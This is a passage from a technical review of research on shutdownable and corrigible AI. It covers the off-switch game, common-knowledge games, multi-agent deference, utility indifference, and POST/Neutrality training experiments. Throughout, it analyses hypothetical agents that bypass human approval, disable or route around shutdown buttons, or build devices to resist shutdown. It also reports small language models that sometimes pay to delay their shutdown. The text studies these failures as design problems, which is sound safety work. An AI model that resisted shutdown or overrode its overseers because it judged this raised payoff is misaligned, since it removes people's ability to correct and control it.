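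It is less clear whether real mistakes fit this model. Of the people in Yan's study who ruled on every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. These results fit the model reasonably well. But 35% allowed the agent to permanently delete an old file, and 35% allowed it to read private messages. The invoice example fits even worse, because people miss the harm when the prompt hides it, and a larger harm would be no easier to see.

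### Uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, the agent starts with a prior over the human's preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds an earlier stage in which the agent learns that prior. The human first sends a message listing choices she has made between pairs of options, which in the paper's running example are risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The agent estimates her tastes from the list, then decides whether to make a new recipe, stick with the old one, or propose the new one and let her choose. Because she is boundedly rational, noise can lead her to pick the worse of two options when they are close.

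They prove results for four cases:

- If she is always right and the agent is certain of her utility, deferring ties with the best alternative.
- If she is always right and the agent is uncertain, deferring is always optimal.
- If she is boundedly rational and the agent is certain, deferring is never optimal.
- If she is boundedly rational and the agent is uncertain, it depends on the numbers.

When the human makes mistakes, an agent will defer to her only if it is uncertain about her utility, and even then it may not. Rob, the agent in Neth's example, is uncertain but still books without asking when ε is 2%.

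The proof applies even when the certain agent is wrong, so an agent that has settled on a single wrong estimate of her tastes will not ask either. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent learned from 30 noisy choices. When it kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred. Three methods that kept track of the remaining uncertainty led it to defer in some runs, and their results differed fairly little even though some were much cruder than others. Benavoli and colleagues advise against building such agents on models that give no measure of uncertainty. They also find that if sending a message carries any penalty, a certain agent never defers even to a perfect human, because it otherwise expects the same result whether or not it defers.

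They criticise Wängberg and colleagues for representing a mistaken human as someone who tries to minimise her own utility, which is an odd way to model a mistake. For a single yes-or-no question, though, this doesn't change the numbers, because there is only one wrong answer.

A designer could raise ε* by making the agent less confident than its evidence warrants. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this in simulation, Δ increased, but beyond a certain point the agent became less useful to the human. Its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

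They also warn that the agent may have sources of information about U other than the human's answer. It might then disable its switch, consult another source, and decide what to do. If that source is free and makes fewer mistakes than the human, the agent expects to do better by consulting it than by asking her, even if ε is well below ε*.

### Should the agent overrule a mistaken human?

One could reply that an agent is right to stop asking above ε*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove a version of this in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a human gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot uses them to infer what she wants. The robot that serves her best obeys every order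 if and only if she is perfectly rational. Otherwise it sometimes disobeys, and she is better off for it. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from a robot that can overrule her, although the robot takes longer to learn her preferences from noisier orders.

The hotel example shows this. At ε = 2%, asking is worth 40.5 − 0.02 × 41 = 39.68 and booking is worth 40, so if Rob's prior is right, Alice is better off on average with an assistant that doesn't ask.

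Neth grants that Rob is being rational, and that the choice also looks fine to an outside observer if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to get the prior right. If the human's answers can mislead, a strange prior can stop Rob from asking, so designers still have to get it right.

Some numbers strengthen Neth's reply. Suppose Rob has the confident prior, but the doubtful one is correct. Rob still books without asking, which is actually worth 10, while asking would have been worth 18 − 0.02 × 26 = 17.48. So not asking gains 0.32 if Rob's prior is correct and loses 7.48 if the doubtful one is. A designer who thinks the doubtful prior has more than about a 4% chance of being correct should want Rob to ask. Rob would ask if his own prior included that doubt, so the problem arises when the designer has the doubt and Rob doesn't.

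Milli and colleagues' theorem assumes that the robot's models are correct, but they consider it almost certain that models of human preferences and behaviour will be wrong. A robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about obeys less than it should. They recommend that robots eventually judge for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers make them err on the side of obedience.

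In another of Neth's examples, Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Because ε* is a ratio, multiplying every gain and loss by a million leaves it unchanged, so the higher stakes do not make Rob more careful. If Rob is as confident about the sky as about the hotel, Rob will go ahead without asking anyone once the error rate exceeds 1.2%.

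## Errors about what the other side knows

In the off-switch game the human knows U, so when she answers wrongly, it is because she is noisy, hasty or misled by a prompt. Garber and colleagues study a human who reasons perfectly but doesn't see everything the agent sees. In their partially observable off-switch game, each side observes part of the situation. The agent's three options and the shared payoff are the same as before, asking is free, and both sides know the rules. (Aran Nayebi has since used this game in proofs about agents that rank obedience above the task.)

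Their main example is about deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The agent has some code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, which suits 1.0, or modern code, which suits 2.0. Neither side can see what the other sees, and all four combinations are equally likely. Leaving the code alone is worth 0, and running it is worth:

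| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the agent always waits. On version 1.0 the human weighs a gain of 3 against a loss of 5 and refuses, while on version 2.0 she weighs a loss of 1 against a gain of 5 and approves. The code runs only on version 2.0, so the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Suppose the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then runs on both versions, and modern code runs only on 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the most any pair of policies can achieve. An agent that maximises the shared payoff therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

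Her answers about legacy code are always wrong, a signal error rate of 100%. She refuses it on 1.0, where it would help, and approves it on 2.0, where it does harm, although her reasoning is sound given what she can see. The agent calculates that asking about legacy code is worth −0.5 and running it is worth 1, so Δ is −1.5. For modern code, her answers are always right and Δ is 2.5. Her overall error rate of 50% does not show this difference between legacy and modern code.

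If the agent tells the human what the code is, she can approve exactly the two good combinations, and always waiting is worth (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the agent loses nothing by always waiting if the human already knows everything relevant that it knows, or if it can tell her all of it. They also prove that the agent loses nothing by never waiting if it knows everything relevant that she knows. In the original off-switch game, the agent loses nothing by always waiting because it knows nothing about U that the human doesn't.

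### Better information, fewer questions

Between these extremes, one might expect an agent to ask more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show that this is false with a variant of the same game. There are now three equally likely versions, and the agent sees whether the code is of type A or type B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
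| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, she approves on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, because running unknown code on 1.0 or 1.1 does harm on average. The agent then does best by always waiting, which is worth (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she sees the whole number, she can also approve on 1.1. This gains the payoff of 3 for type B code but also allows the payoff of −2 for type A code. She now blocks type A code only on version 1.0, where it would have worked. So the agent does better if it runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B. That policy is worth 8/6 (about 1.33), compared with 7/6 (about 1.17) for always waiting.

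A designer rarely knows exactly how much the human sees. Suppose she notices the second digit with probability q, and the agent can't tell on which occasions. For type A code, waiting is worth 1 − 2q/3 and running it is worth 2/3, so

Δ = 1/3 − 2q/3,

which is positive only while q is below one half. A designer who puts q at 45% expects an agent that always asks. If q is really 55% and the agent knows it, the agent runs all type A code without asking, and that is half of everything it proposes. The average payoff rises by less than 0.02 as a result, so nobody would notice the change by watching how well the system performs.

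The designer also cannot avoid this problem by always assuming that the human sees a little less, or a little more, than she seems to. In the first file-deletion game, let r be the probability that she sees the code type. Always waiting is worth 1 + r, and running legacy code unasked is still worth 7/4, so the agent always asks only if r is above 3/4. Deference fails in that game if the designer has overestimated what she sees, but in the variant it fails if the designer has underestimated it.

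Restricting what the agent sees can backfire too. In another of the paper's examples, an agent offers to fix bugs for a programmer who is equally likely to be a novice or an expert. She knows her own skill, and the agent sees whether her code has few, some or many bugs, which are also equally likely. Its help is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice, and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. When there are many bugs, both types benefit, so the agent fixes them. When there are few or some, it waits for her to decide. This policy leads to the right choice in every case and is worth 11/6.

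The agent asks less often if it can no longer tell "some" bugs from "many". Always asking would be worth 9/6, because the expert would refuse help even when she had many bugs. Asking only when there are few bugs, and otherwise fixing the code without asking, is worth 10/6, so the agent does that.

Letting the agent send messages has similarly uneven effects. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the agent observes one of three facts. If it can't communicate, it always waits. If it can send one of two messages, it almost never waits. With three messages, enough to report whichever fact it observed, always waiting is optimal again. Adding a status display that shows most of what the agent knows may therefore lead to less deference than having no display.

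These results don't depend on the human inferring anything from being asked. In the first file-deletion game, a shrewd human could work out that the code must be modern, since the agent would have already run legacy code. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores such clues, and the version-number and bug-fixing examples have the same results. Extra information can also make that human worse off. In one small game, the average payoff falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when she learns more, so an agent that controlled what she saw would have a reason to withhold information.

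Garber and colleagues argue that an agent that avoids shutdown is still a worry even if it bypasses the human only when that raises her payoff, because the payoff in the model may leave out part of what she cares about. They leave open how often games like these arise in practice. Their examples prove that informing the human more does not always make the agent ask more, but it may do so in most real cases.

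### Almost common knowledge

All of these calculations assume that the rules of the game are common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Real people and machines have at best a few levels of this knowledge. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that players with a large but finite number of levels can behave completely differently from players with common knowledge.

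In Rubinstein's game, two players have to coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two situations they are in, and they communicate by e-mails that occasionally go missing. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, recast the players as two generals. If both attack an unprepared enemy, each gets 1. A general who attacks a prepared enemy, or attacks alone, gets a large loss, say −4. A general who doesn't attack gets 0. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the enemy is prepared, and only the first general knows whether it is. If it is unprepared, he sends a messenger to the second general, and the two keep confirming each other's messages until a messenger gets lost. Each messenger has a 1% chance of getting lost.

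1. Suppose the second general hears nothing. Either the enemy is prepared, which has a probability of 2%, or the first messenger got lost, which has a probability of 0.98%. The enemy is therefore prepared with a probability of about 67%, and he stays put.
2. Suppose the first general has sent his message but receives no confirmation. Either his message got lost or the confirmation did. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. So the second general has probably heard nothing and is staying put, and the first general stays put too.
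3. Suppose the second general has the message but hears nothing after confirming it. By the same reasoning, his confirmation probably got lost, so the first general is staying put, and so is he.

The argument holds for any number of messages. Even if a thousand get through, so that both generals know the enemy is unprepared, both know that both know it, and so on for hundreds of levels, neither attacks. If the enemy's unpreparedness were common knowledge, attacking together would be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither general could gain by changing only his own choice.

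The generals do much better if they stop confirming each other's messages. Suppose the first general sends a single message and attacks, and the second attacks if the message arrives. They then attack together 97% of the time. The first general has a 1% chance of attacking alone, which he accepts because it is below 20%.

Morris and Shin explain the difference using common p-belief. Something is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. When the single message arrives, it is common 99%-belief that the enemy is unprepared. With endless confirmations, it never becomes even common 50%-belief. How the two sides communicate therefore matters more than how many levels of knowledge they reach. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar result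 with a mediator who informs both players in the same way, which lets them coordinate as long as messages fail rarely enough.

Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, ask which equilibria survive every disturbance of this kind. They call an equilibrium robust if every game whose payoffs are almost always the original ones has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. Many games have no robust equilibrium, including some with an equilibrium where any player would strictly lose by deviating. A generalised form of risk dominance is enough to guarantee robustness. In the simplest two-player games, this means that each player's equilibrium choice is still best when the other is somewhat less than 50% likely to make theirs.

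### Whether shared payoffs prevent the collapse

If the e-mail game carried over to the off-switch game, a tiny doubt about what the other side believes could destroy deference. According to Morris and Shin, though, coordination between the generals collapses only if they have different objectives and cannot commit to a plan beforehand. Their objectives differ because each would rather the other attacked alone than attack alone himself.

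In the off-switch game, the payoffs are shared. Morris and Shin make the generals' payoffs shared too, so that a general who stays behind also gets −4 when the other attacks alone. With the numbers above, whatever system of messages the generals use, there is then an equilibrium in which they attack together at least 90% of the time.

When two players have the same payoff, the best pair of policies is always an equilibrium, because a player who gained by deviating would raise the shared payoff above its maximum. A small change in the probabilities changes the value of each pair only slightly, so a pair that is clearly the best stays the best. Takashi Ui's *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* (2001) covers this case. In a potential game, a single function records what every player gains by changing their own action, and a shared payoff is such a function. Ui proved that an outcome that uniquely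 maximises the function is robust, provided that players who have the nominal payoffs know that they have them.

Ui's theorem therefore applies here, and the warning in Kajii and Morris's negative results mostly doesn't. But the theorem shows that the best outcome is robust, and the best outcome need not be a deferential one. In the file-deletion game, the best pair of policies has the agent running legacy code without asking, and that behaviour is as robust as deference is elsewhere. The theorem also guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists, so the generals with shared payoffs could still both stay put, each because he expects the other to.

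The protection disappears if the payoffs aren't shared. The sign error in the utility function of Carey's agent gives it a different objective from the human's, and small doubts about each other's beliefs can then matter a great deal. In *Payoff Continuity in Incomplete Information Games*, Kajii and Morris identify when two sets of beliefs lead to similar payoffs in every game. The beliefs must give similar probabilities to all events, and there must be approximate common knowledge that they do. A designer who has the probabilities nearly right has met only the first requirement.

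Commitment is another solution. Morris and Shin note that generals with different objectives can still coordinate if they commit to a plan before sending any messages. A hard-coded shutdown response like Carey's is such a commitment, but an agent that recalculates what to do each time it hears from the human has not committed to anything.

### Several agents at once

Payoffs are least likely to be shared when several agents are involved. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether agents that each defer when alone will also defer together. They start with agents that share a payoff but may have different beliefs about it. If the payoff when both act is the sum of what each action is worth alone, agents that defer alone also defer together. The second agent's choice adds the same amount to each of the first agent's options, so it doesn't change which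 option the first agent prefers.

Deference can fail when two agents' actions interact. Agrawal and colleagues show that an agent with a bell-shaped prior, facing a noisily rational human, defers if and only if the mean of its prior is at most σ²/2β from zero. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so an agent whose prior has a mean of 0.4 defers when alone. But if the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, and the other agent acts, the first agent's action adds 0.55 on average. This exceeds the limit, so the first agent acts without asking. If both agents have this prior, there is an equilibrium in which neither asks.

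Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the additive case is "knife-edge rather than robust", which seems too strong. The same agent would have tolerated a bonus of up to 0.1, and one whose mean was 0 would have tolerated up to 0.5. Any agent that strictly prefers to ask when alone can tolerate some interaction. Their result does show that testing agents one at a time doesn't reveal how much interaction they can tolerate.

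Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study pairs of agents that can each choose between two actions or ask a human to choose. As the human becomes more rational, agents that can't get in each other's way ask more, as one would expect, but agents that are unsure whether their interests conflict ask less in some cases. This result comes from computing equilibria for a few particular games, so it is hard to say how common the effect is.

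They get a cleaner result for a defending agent that faces an adversary and can consult a human who has seen the adversary's move. If the human is perfectly rational and on the defender's side, any uncertainty about the relevant payoffs gives the defender a reason to consult her, as in the one-agent game.

Deference is harder to sustain when agents are open rivals. Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to the undersea cable network. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system would wait if the other were switched off, since waiting is then worth 5 and acting 4. With both running, there are two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both act.

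Which equilibrium the two systems reach depends on what each expects the other to do. If the other system waits with probability w, waiting is worth 2 + 4w and acting is worth 3 + w, so waiting is better whenever w is above one third. Because this threshold is below one half, waiting meets Kajii and Morris's risk-dominance condition, and the equilibrium in which both systems wait is robust.

Which equilibrium is robust depends on how much a country loses by waiting while its rival acts. If the payoff in that case were −2 instead of 2, each system would wait only if it were at least 71% sure that the other would too. Both systems would then act in the robust equilibrium, even though each would defer if it were the only one running.

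## Indifference to shutdown and preferences with gaps

In the off-switch game, an agent defers because it expects to gain from the human's answer, and the errors described so far shrink that gain. Other designs don't rely on that gain and instead try to shape the agent's preferences so that it has no reason to care whether anyone shuts it down.

Utility indifference is the oldest of these designs. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) described an AI with uncertain motives and a person ready to destroy it with a detonator at the first hint of defection. An AI that cares about surviving has reason to take control of the detonator or the person, and making it indifferent to being destroyed removes that reason.

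Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an online encyclopedia article, explains the method. The designer gives the agent a utility function in two parts. If nobody presses the shutdown button, the first part applies and rewards the ordinary task. If someone presses it, the second part applies and rewards shutting down. One part will almost always offer the agent more than the other, so the agent will want to control the button. Armstrong's remedy is to add a compensating payment, θ, to the shutdown part:

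θ = (the most the agent can expect if nobody presses the button) − (the most it can expect if somebody does)

Adding the same number to the value of every shutdown outcome doesn't change which of them the agent likes best, so it still shuts down in the same way. The added number only makes shutting down and continuing to run equally good for the agent.

The agent from the start of the report has a task worth 10, values being off at 0, and faces a 20% chance that someone will press the switch. Its payment is 10, so leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10. Disabling the switch reduces the value by 1, to 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

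### Why the margin is zero

Suppose the payment is wrong by an amount e, so that shutting down is worth 10 + e. Anything the agent does that raises the probability of shutdown by d then changes its expected utility by d × e. If e is negative, the agent gains by making shutdown less likely. If e is positive, it gains by making shutdown more likely. Only e = 0 removes both motives, so an error of any size gives the agent a reason to interfere. (In the terms of the margin lemma, the lead m is zero.)

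The only remaining deterrent is the utility the agent loses by interfering. If disabling the switch loses it 1 unit, the agent in the example leaves the switch alone unless the compensation for shutdown is more than 5 too low. If it loses only 0.01, it will disable the switch over a shortfall of just over 0.05, or half a percent of the task's value. Setting the compensation too high is riskier still in this example, because an agent that can guarantee its own shutdown raises the probability from 20% to 100%. If doing so loses it 0.01, it will do so once the compensation is more than 0.0125 too high.

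The agent calculates the payment from its own estimates, which protects the scheme against one important error. An agent that greatly overvalues its task will also overvalue the compensation for losing it, and the two mistakes cancel. Carey's sign error, which ruined the incentive to defer, doesn't upset this balance. But the payment has to match what the agent expects at the moment it could interfere. If the agent calculates the payment at another time, or by a rougher method than it uses for its plans, the payment and the expectation will differ at least slightly.

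### Carey's button-avoidance games

Carey shows that very little is needed to change an indifferent agent's choice. The games build on the earlier one, in which a sign error makes one agent in ten favour a risky action and a hard-coded response makes every agent obey a shutdown order. In the new games, the agent can also reach the risky outcome without passing the point where the human can give that order. Without compensation, the faulty agent takes this route.

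A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because it gives sound and faulty agents alike a reason to shut down, and the human gets no useful work from either.

Carey then tries a simple form of utility indifference. An agent that shuts down receives whatever it would have expected to earn from carrying on once it had reached the button. The result depends on a detail:

- If going around the button costs the agent a trivial amount, it goes past the button and obeys the order. The human can again expect 0.9.
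- If going around the button earns the agent a trivial amount, it goes around. The human's expected result is then negative, whatever policy she follows.

Carey thinks the benefit is as realistic as the cost, since an agent might find another use for the button's materials or computing power. The two games can also describe an agent that can remove the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown. Indifference therefore gives an agent no reason to keep its own button working or to build one into its successors, both of which Soares and colleagues require.

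One could instead continually adjust the compensating reward so that being shut down is always exactly as good as avoiding it. The agent's best options would then often tie, leaving its choice undefined. Making the agent defer to the human whenever it is indifferent would break these ties. Carey objects that such an agent is indifferent wherever it can shut itself down or change the probability of shutdown, so it would have to defer in all of those situations. There would be little point in giving it any autonomy. The rule also fails if the reward is off by even a millionth, because the agent then has a preference and is no longer indifferent.

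The compensation term θ has a further fault, which Arbital credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein with identifying. Its formula subtracts what the agent can expect after a press, so θ rises when those prospects get worse. If the agent damages its shutdown function and makes the outcome of a press worse by 3, θ goes up by 3 and the agent loses nothing. An agent that takes future compensation into account therefore behaves as if only its ordinary task mattered, while one that ignores it disagrees with its future self about what the compensation should be.

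### Options that have no ranking

Indifference is fragile because the slightest improvement to either option breaks the tie. But someone can also lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. Suppose someone can't decide between a career in medicine and a career in music. If she were indifferent, an extra dollar a year in either career would settle the matter, but for most people in her position it wouldn't.

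Philosophers call one kind of lack of preference a preferential gap. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, defines it by what the agent chooses. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X when it has to choose between them, and it lacks a preference if it picks at random. An agent that lacks a preference is indifferent if improving or worsening either option always produces a preference. It has a preferential gap if at least one such change doesn't. An agent with a gap somewhere has incomplete preferences.

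Gaps in an agent's preferences offer a way around Thornley's earlier theorem that an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed. Preventing the press, leaving the button alone and pressing it are lotteries over the same two prospects with different odds. An agent that prefers one prospect also prefers better odds of getting it, so it manipulates the button. One of the theorem's assumptions, as Thorstad sets them out, is that the agent cares only about what follows from the manipulation, not about the act itself. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between the two prospects, and if that lack of preference is a gap, small errors won't make it apply.

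### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

A trajectory is the whole course of an agent's operation until it shuts down, and its length is the time that takes. Thornley proposes to train agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, which has two parts:

1. Among trajectories of equal length, there are many pairs in which the agent prefers one to the other.
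2. If two trajectories differ in length, the agent never prefers either of them.

Thornley argues in four steps that an agent like this won't choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it.

1. Real choices are between lotteries, because the agent doesn't know for certain what will follow from its actions. Under three further conditions, POST extends to them: the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give some probability to the same set of lengths.
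2. A competent agent never gives a possible length a probability of exactly zero, because no evidence could then change its mind. So even resisting and allowing shutdown are lotteries over the same lengths, with different odds, and the agent can have a preference between them.
3. A competent agent doesn't pay to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference among. Thornley's example is an ice cream shop that picks your free flavour by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the server to bias the wheel.
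4. The agent has no preference among lengths, so it won't pay to shift probability between them.

Thornley calls the result Neutrality. In its exact form, it concerns two lotteries, X and Y, that give positive probability to the same lengths. The agent always chooses X if it prefers X to Y given at least one of those lengths and likes X at least as much as Y given each of the others.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose designers failed to give it the right goal, so it cares only about making paperclips. The agent can resist shutdown by giving up one paperclip, which makes an early shutdown much less likely.

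| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each possible shutdown time. Allowing it yields more paperclips whether shutdown comes early (1 rather than 0) or late (3 rather than 2), so the neutral agent allows it.

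Neutrality doesn't settle cases where one action is better at one length and the other action is better at a different length. Thornley derives a stronger condition for these cases, Neutrality+, using further assumptions about how the agent compares gains at different lengths. The agent scores each action by adding up its expected utility given each length, ignoring how likely the action makes each length. Allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, and resisting it scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down, although it may know that it can.

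### Which errors a gap absorbs

Suppose the designer has badly underestimated what survival is worth to the paperclip agent, and a late shutdown yields 1,000 more paperclips whatever the agent does. If the designer had fixed a compensating reward in advance, the agent would have an enormous motive to stay on. The neutral agent compares 1,003 paperclips with 1,002 and still allows shutdown. POST tolerates this kind of error at any size, while utility indifference has no margin for it, because POST's preference gap covers every pair of different-length trajectories and no improvement to the longer one can close it.

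Errors about the odds of shutdown do no direct harm either. The agent ignores those odds, so it can misjudge them by any amount as long as it doesn't set any of them to zero.

The gap doesn't protect against errors about how much the agent would lose by resisting. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown leads by 4 to 2 under Neutrality+. If the agent believed that resisting and surviving would bring more than 2 extra paperclips, it would resist. If it stood to lose only a hundredth of a paperclip at each length by resisting, it would resist for just over 0.02 extra.

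An agent could come to believe this without making a mistake. Thornley describes a version in which surviving after resistance is evidence that the agent is powerful and so can make 10 paperclips afterwards instead of 2. Resisting then scores 10 and allowing scores 4. Thornley expects such cases to matter little in practice, for two reasons. Surviving after allowing shutdown also suggests that the agent can achieve more, because the humans seem likely to let it pursue its goal. And surviving after a feeble attempt to resist is even stronger evidence of power than surviving after a determined one, so the agent will prefer the feeble attempt. In Thornley's example, the feeble attempt raises the agent's chance of surviving from 10% to 10.01%.

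Carey's pair of games also applies here almost unchanged. A neutral agent won't go around the button if doing so loses it a trivial amount, but Neutrality requires it to go around if doing so earns it a trivial amount at every length. In Thornley's example, the agent builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because the spot is convenient. Thornley calls this accidental resistance, since the agent would have left a button elsewhere alone, and recommends having several ways to shut the agent down so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

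That seems a fair answer if the benefit comes from the location. It is weaker if the benefit comes from the shutdown equipment itself, as in Carey's example of reusing its parts, because an agent that benefits from dismantling one button may also benefit from dismantling the rest. Thornley thinks resistance will nearly always use time, energy and computing power that the agent could put toward its goal. Designers can also train the agent to dislike resisting. Even a weak and patchy dislike helps, since a neutral agent needs only some reason not to resist.

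### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley's proposal comes with a training method. In Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, simple agents learned to collect coins in gridworlds, small maps divided into squares. A typical map switches the agent off after a few moves but has a button that delays this, so the agent can choose a short trajectory or a long one. The agent plays the same map many times without remembering its earlier choices, and a coin of value c earns it

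λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the current run, a is how many times the agent has already chosen the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a trajectory of that length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks each time the agent repeats a length. The agent can't remember what it chose before, so it can't alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random. Thornley and colleagues proved that to maximize expected reward, the agent must choose each length equally often and collect as much as possible at each length. Their agents learned to come close to this.

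Like θ, m is an estimate of the most an agent can achieve, but an error in it does much less harm. Suppose the designer sets m 10% too low for the long trajectory, which makes that trajectory look too rewarding. With λ at 0.9 and 32 runs per map, the best policy then chooses it a little under 51% of the time. If m is half its true value, the figure rises to about 54%. The agent still chooses at random, so by Thornley's definition it still lacks a preference. In utility indifference, the same mistake would give the agent a definite preference about shutdown.

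The 2024 experiments used a basic learning algorithm and trained each agent on a single map. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 maps and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coin value that an agent collected, given the length it chose. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 when it chooses between two lengths with equal probability and 0 when it always chooses the same one.

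With two standard learning algorithms, the agents scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. An agent gets 0.75 for neutrality if it picks one of two lengths 79% of the time, so these agents chose randomly but far from evenly. They scored 11% and 18% higher for usefulness than agents trained with an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the agents from fitting the training maps too closely. They also trained a language model on 400 written versions of the task, and it scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality on new prompts.

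Those tests show whether an agent chooses randomly between lengths, which is POST. The property that matters for shutdown is Neutrality, which means the agent also won't accept a lower score to make a longer life more likely. The same team later tested this with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain. Here, a model could make a late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at every length. Training reduced the average probability of doing so from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

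This is encouraging because the models had never seen such a choice in training. But a neutral agent would never pay, and these models still gave substantial probability to paying. Paying was rarely their most likely choice, which suggests that they had learned a weak form of the right preference. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so some of its restraint was probably a general aversion to influencing shutdown and not Neutrality.

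### Can gaps survive?

A common objection to incomplete preferences is that others can exploit agents that have them. Suppose an agent has a gap between A and B, and another between B and a slightly worse version of A. It may swap A for B and then B for the worse version of A, ending up with something it likes less than A. A capable agent that noticed this might fill in its gaps, and a POST agent that did so could again care when it shuts down.

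Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. An agent holding B remembers that it gave up A, so it refuses the worse version of A. The gaps also seldom affect the agent's choices after training, because all of a competent agent's choices in the wider world are between lotteries over the same lengths, and under Neutrality+ its preferences over those are complete.

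But Thornley concedes that neutral agents violate another standard condition, Independence. Under Independence, mixing the same third lottery into two options shouldn't reverse the preference between them. Violating it leaves these agents open to a different kind of exploitation and gives them a motive to "manage the news".

Suppose a money-making agent will soon see a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent could earn $3 later, but the humans will probably shut it down first. If it lands tails, the agent will stay on and earn nothing more. The agent can build a robot now that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands heads. Given a late shutdown, the agent expects $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot makes heads a larger share of the cases in which the agent stays on. Given an early shutdown, the agent expects $2 either way, so it builds the robot.

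Once the coin has landed, a neutral agent wouldn't pay to resist, so the trouble arises only if it can commit itself beforehand. In this example, Neutrality+ rules out the robot if building it costs more than about 42 cents. Thornley adds that a neutral agent won't pay to hide such preparations, so people will probably notice them. (Utility indifference has a similar fault in some versions. Arbital describes an agent that gives fixed weights to the button being pressed and unpressed. It could buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, as if that made the ticket more likely to win.)

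Thornley gives much the same answer to the worry that an agent will rewrite its own preferences to avoid exploitation. Doing so is likely to be difficult and resource-intensive, and the least demanding way is likely to be easy to spot. Another worry is that the agent might build helpers that aren't neutral. Thornley replies that copying itself is far easier than training something different, and its copies would be neutral too.

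It is less clear what happens if developers themselves train the gaps away. An ordinary reward depends on the total number of coins, so a longer trajectory gets a higher reward whenever it contains more coins. Cullen and colleagues found that agents trained this way had strong preferences about trajectory length. Their neutral agents learned as fast as the others, but the measure of usefulness in the study takes length as given, so it leaves out the benefit of a longer trajectory. A developer who then trained a neutral agent for total performance would reward it for caring about length.

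### The price of neutrality

Thorstad argues that the main problem with POST is how it treats the benefit of a longer life. He compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay his taxes because he would be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can given each length of life but ignores its power to change that length.

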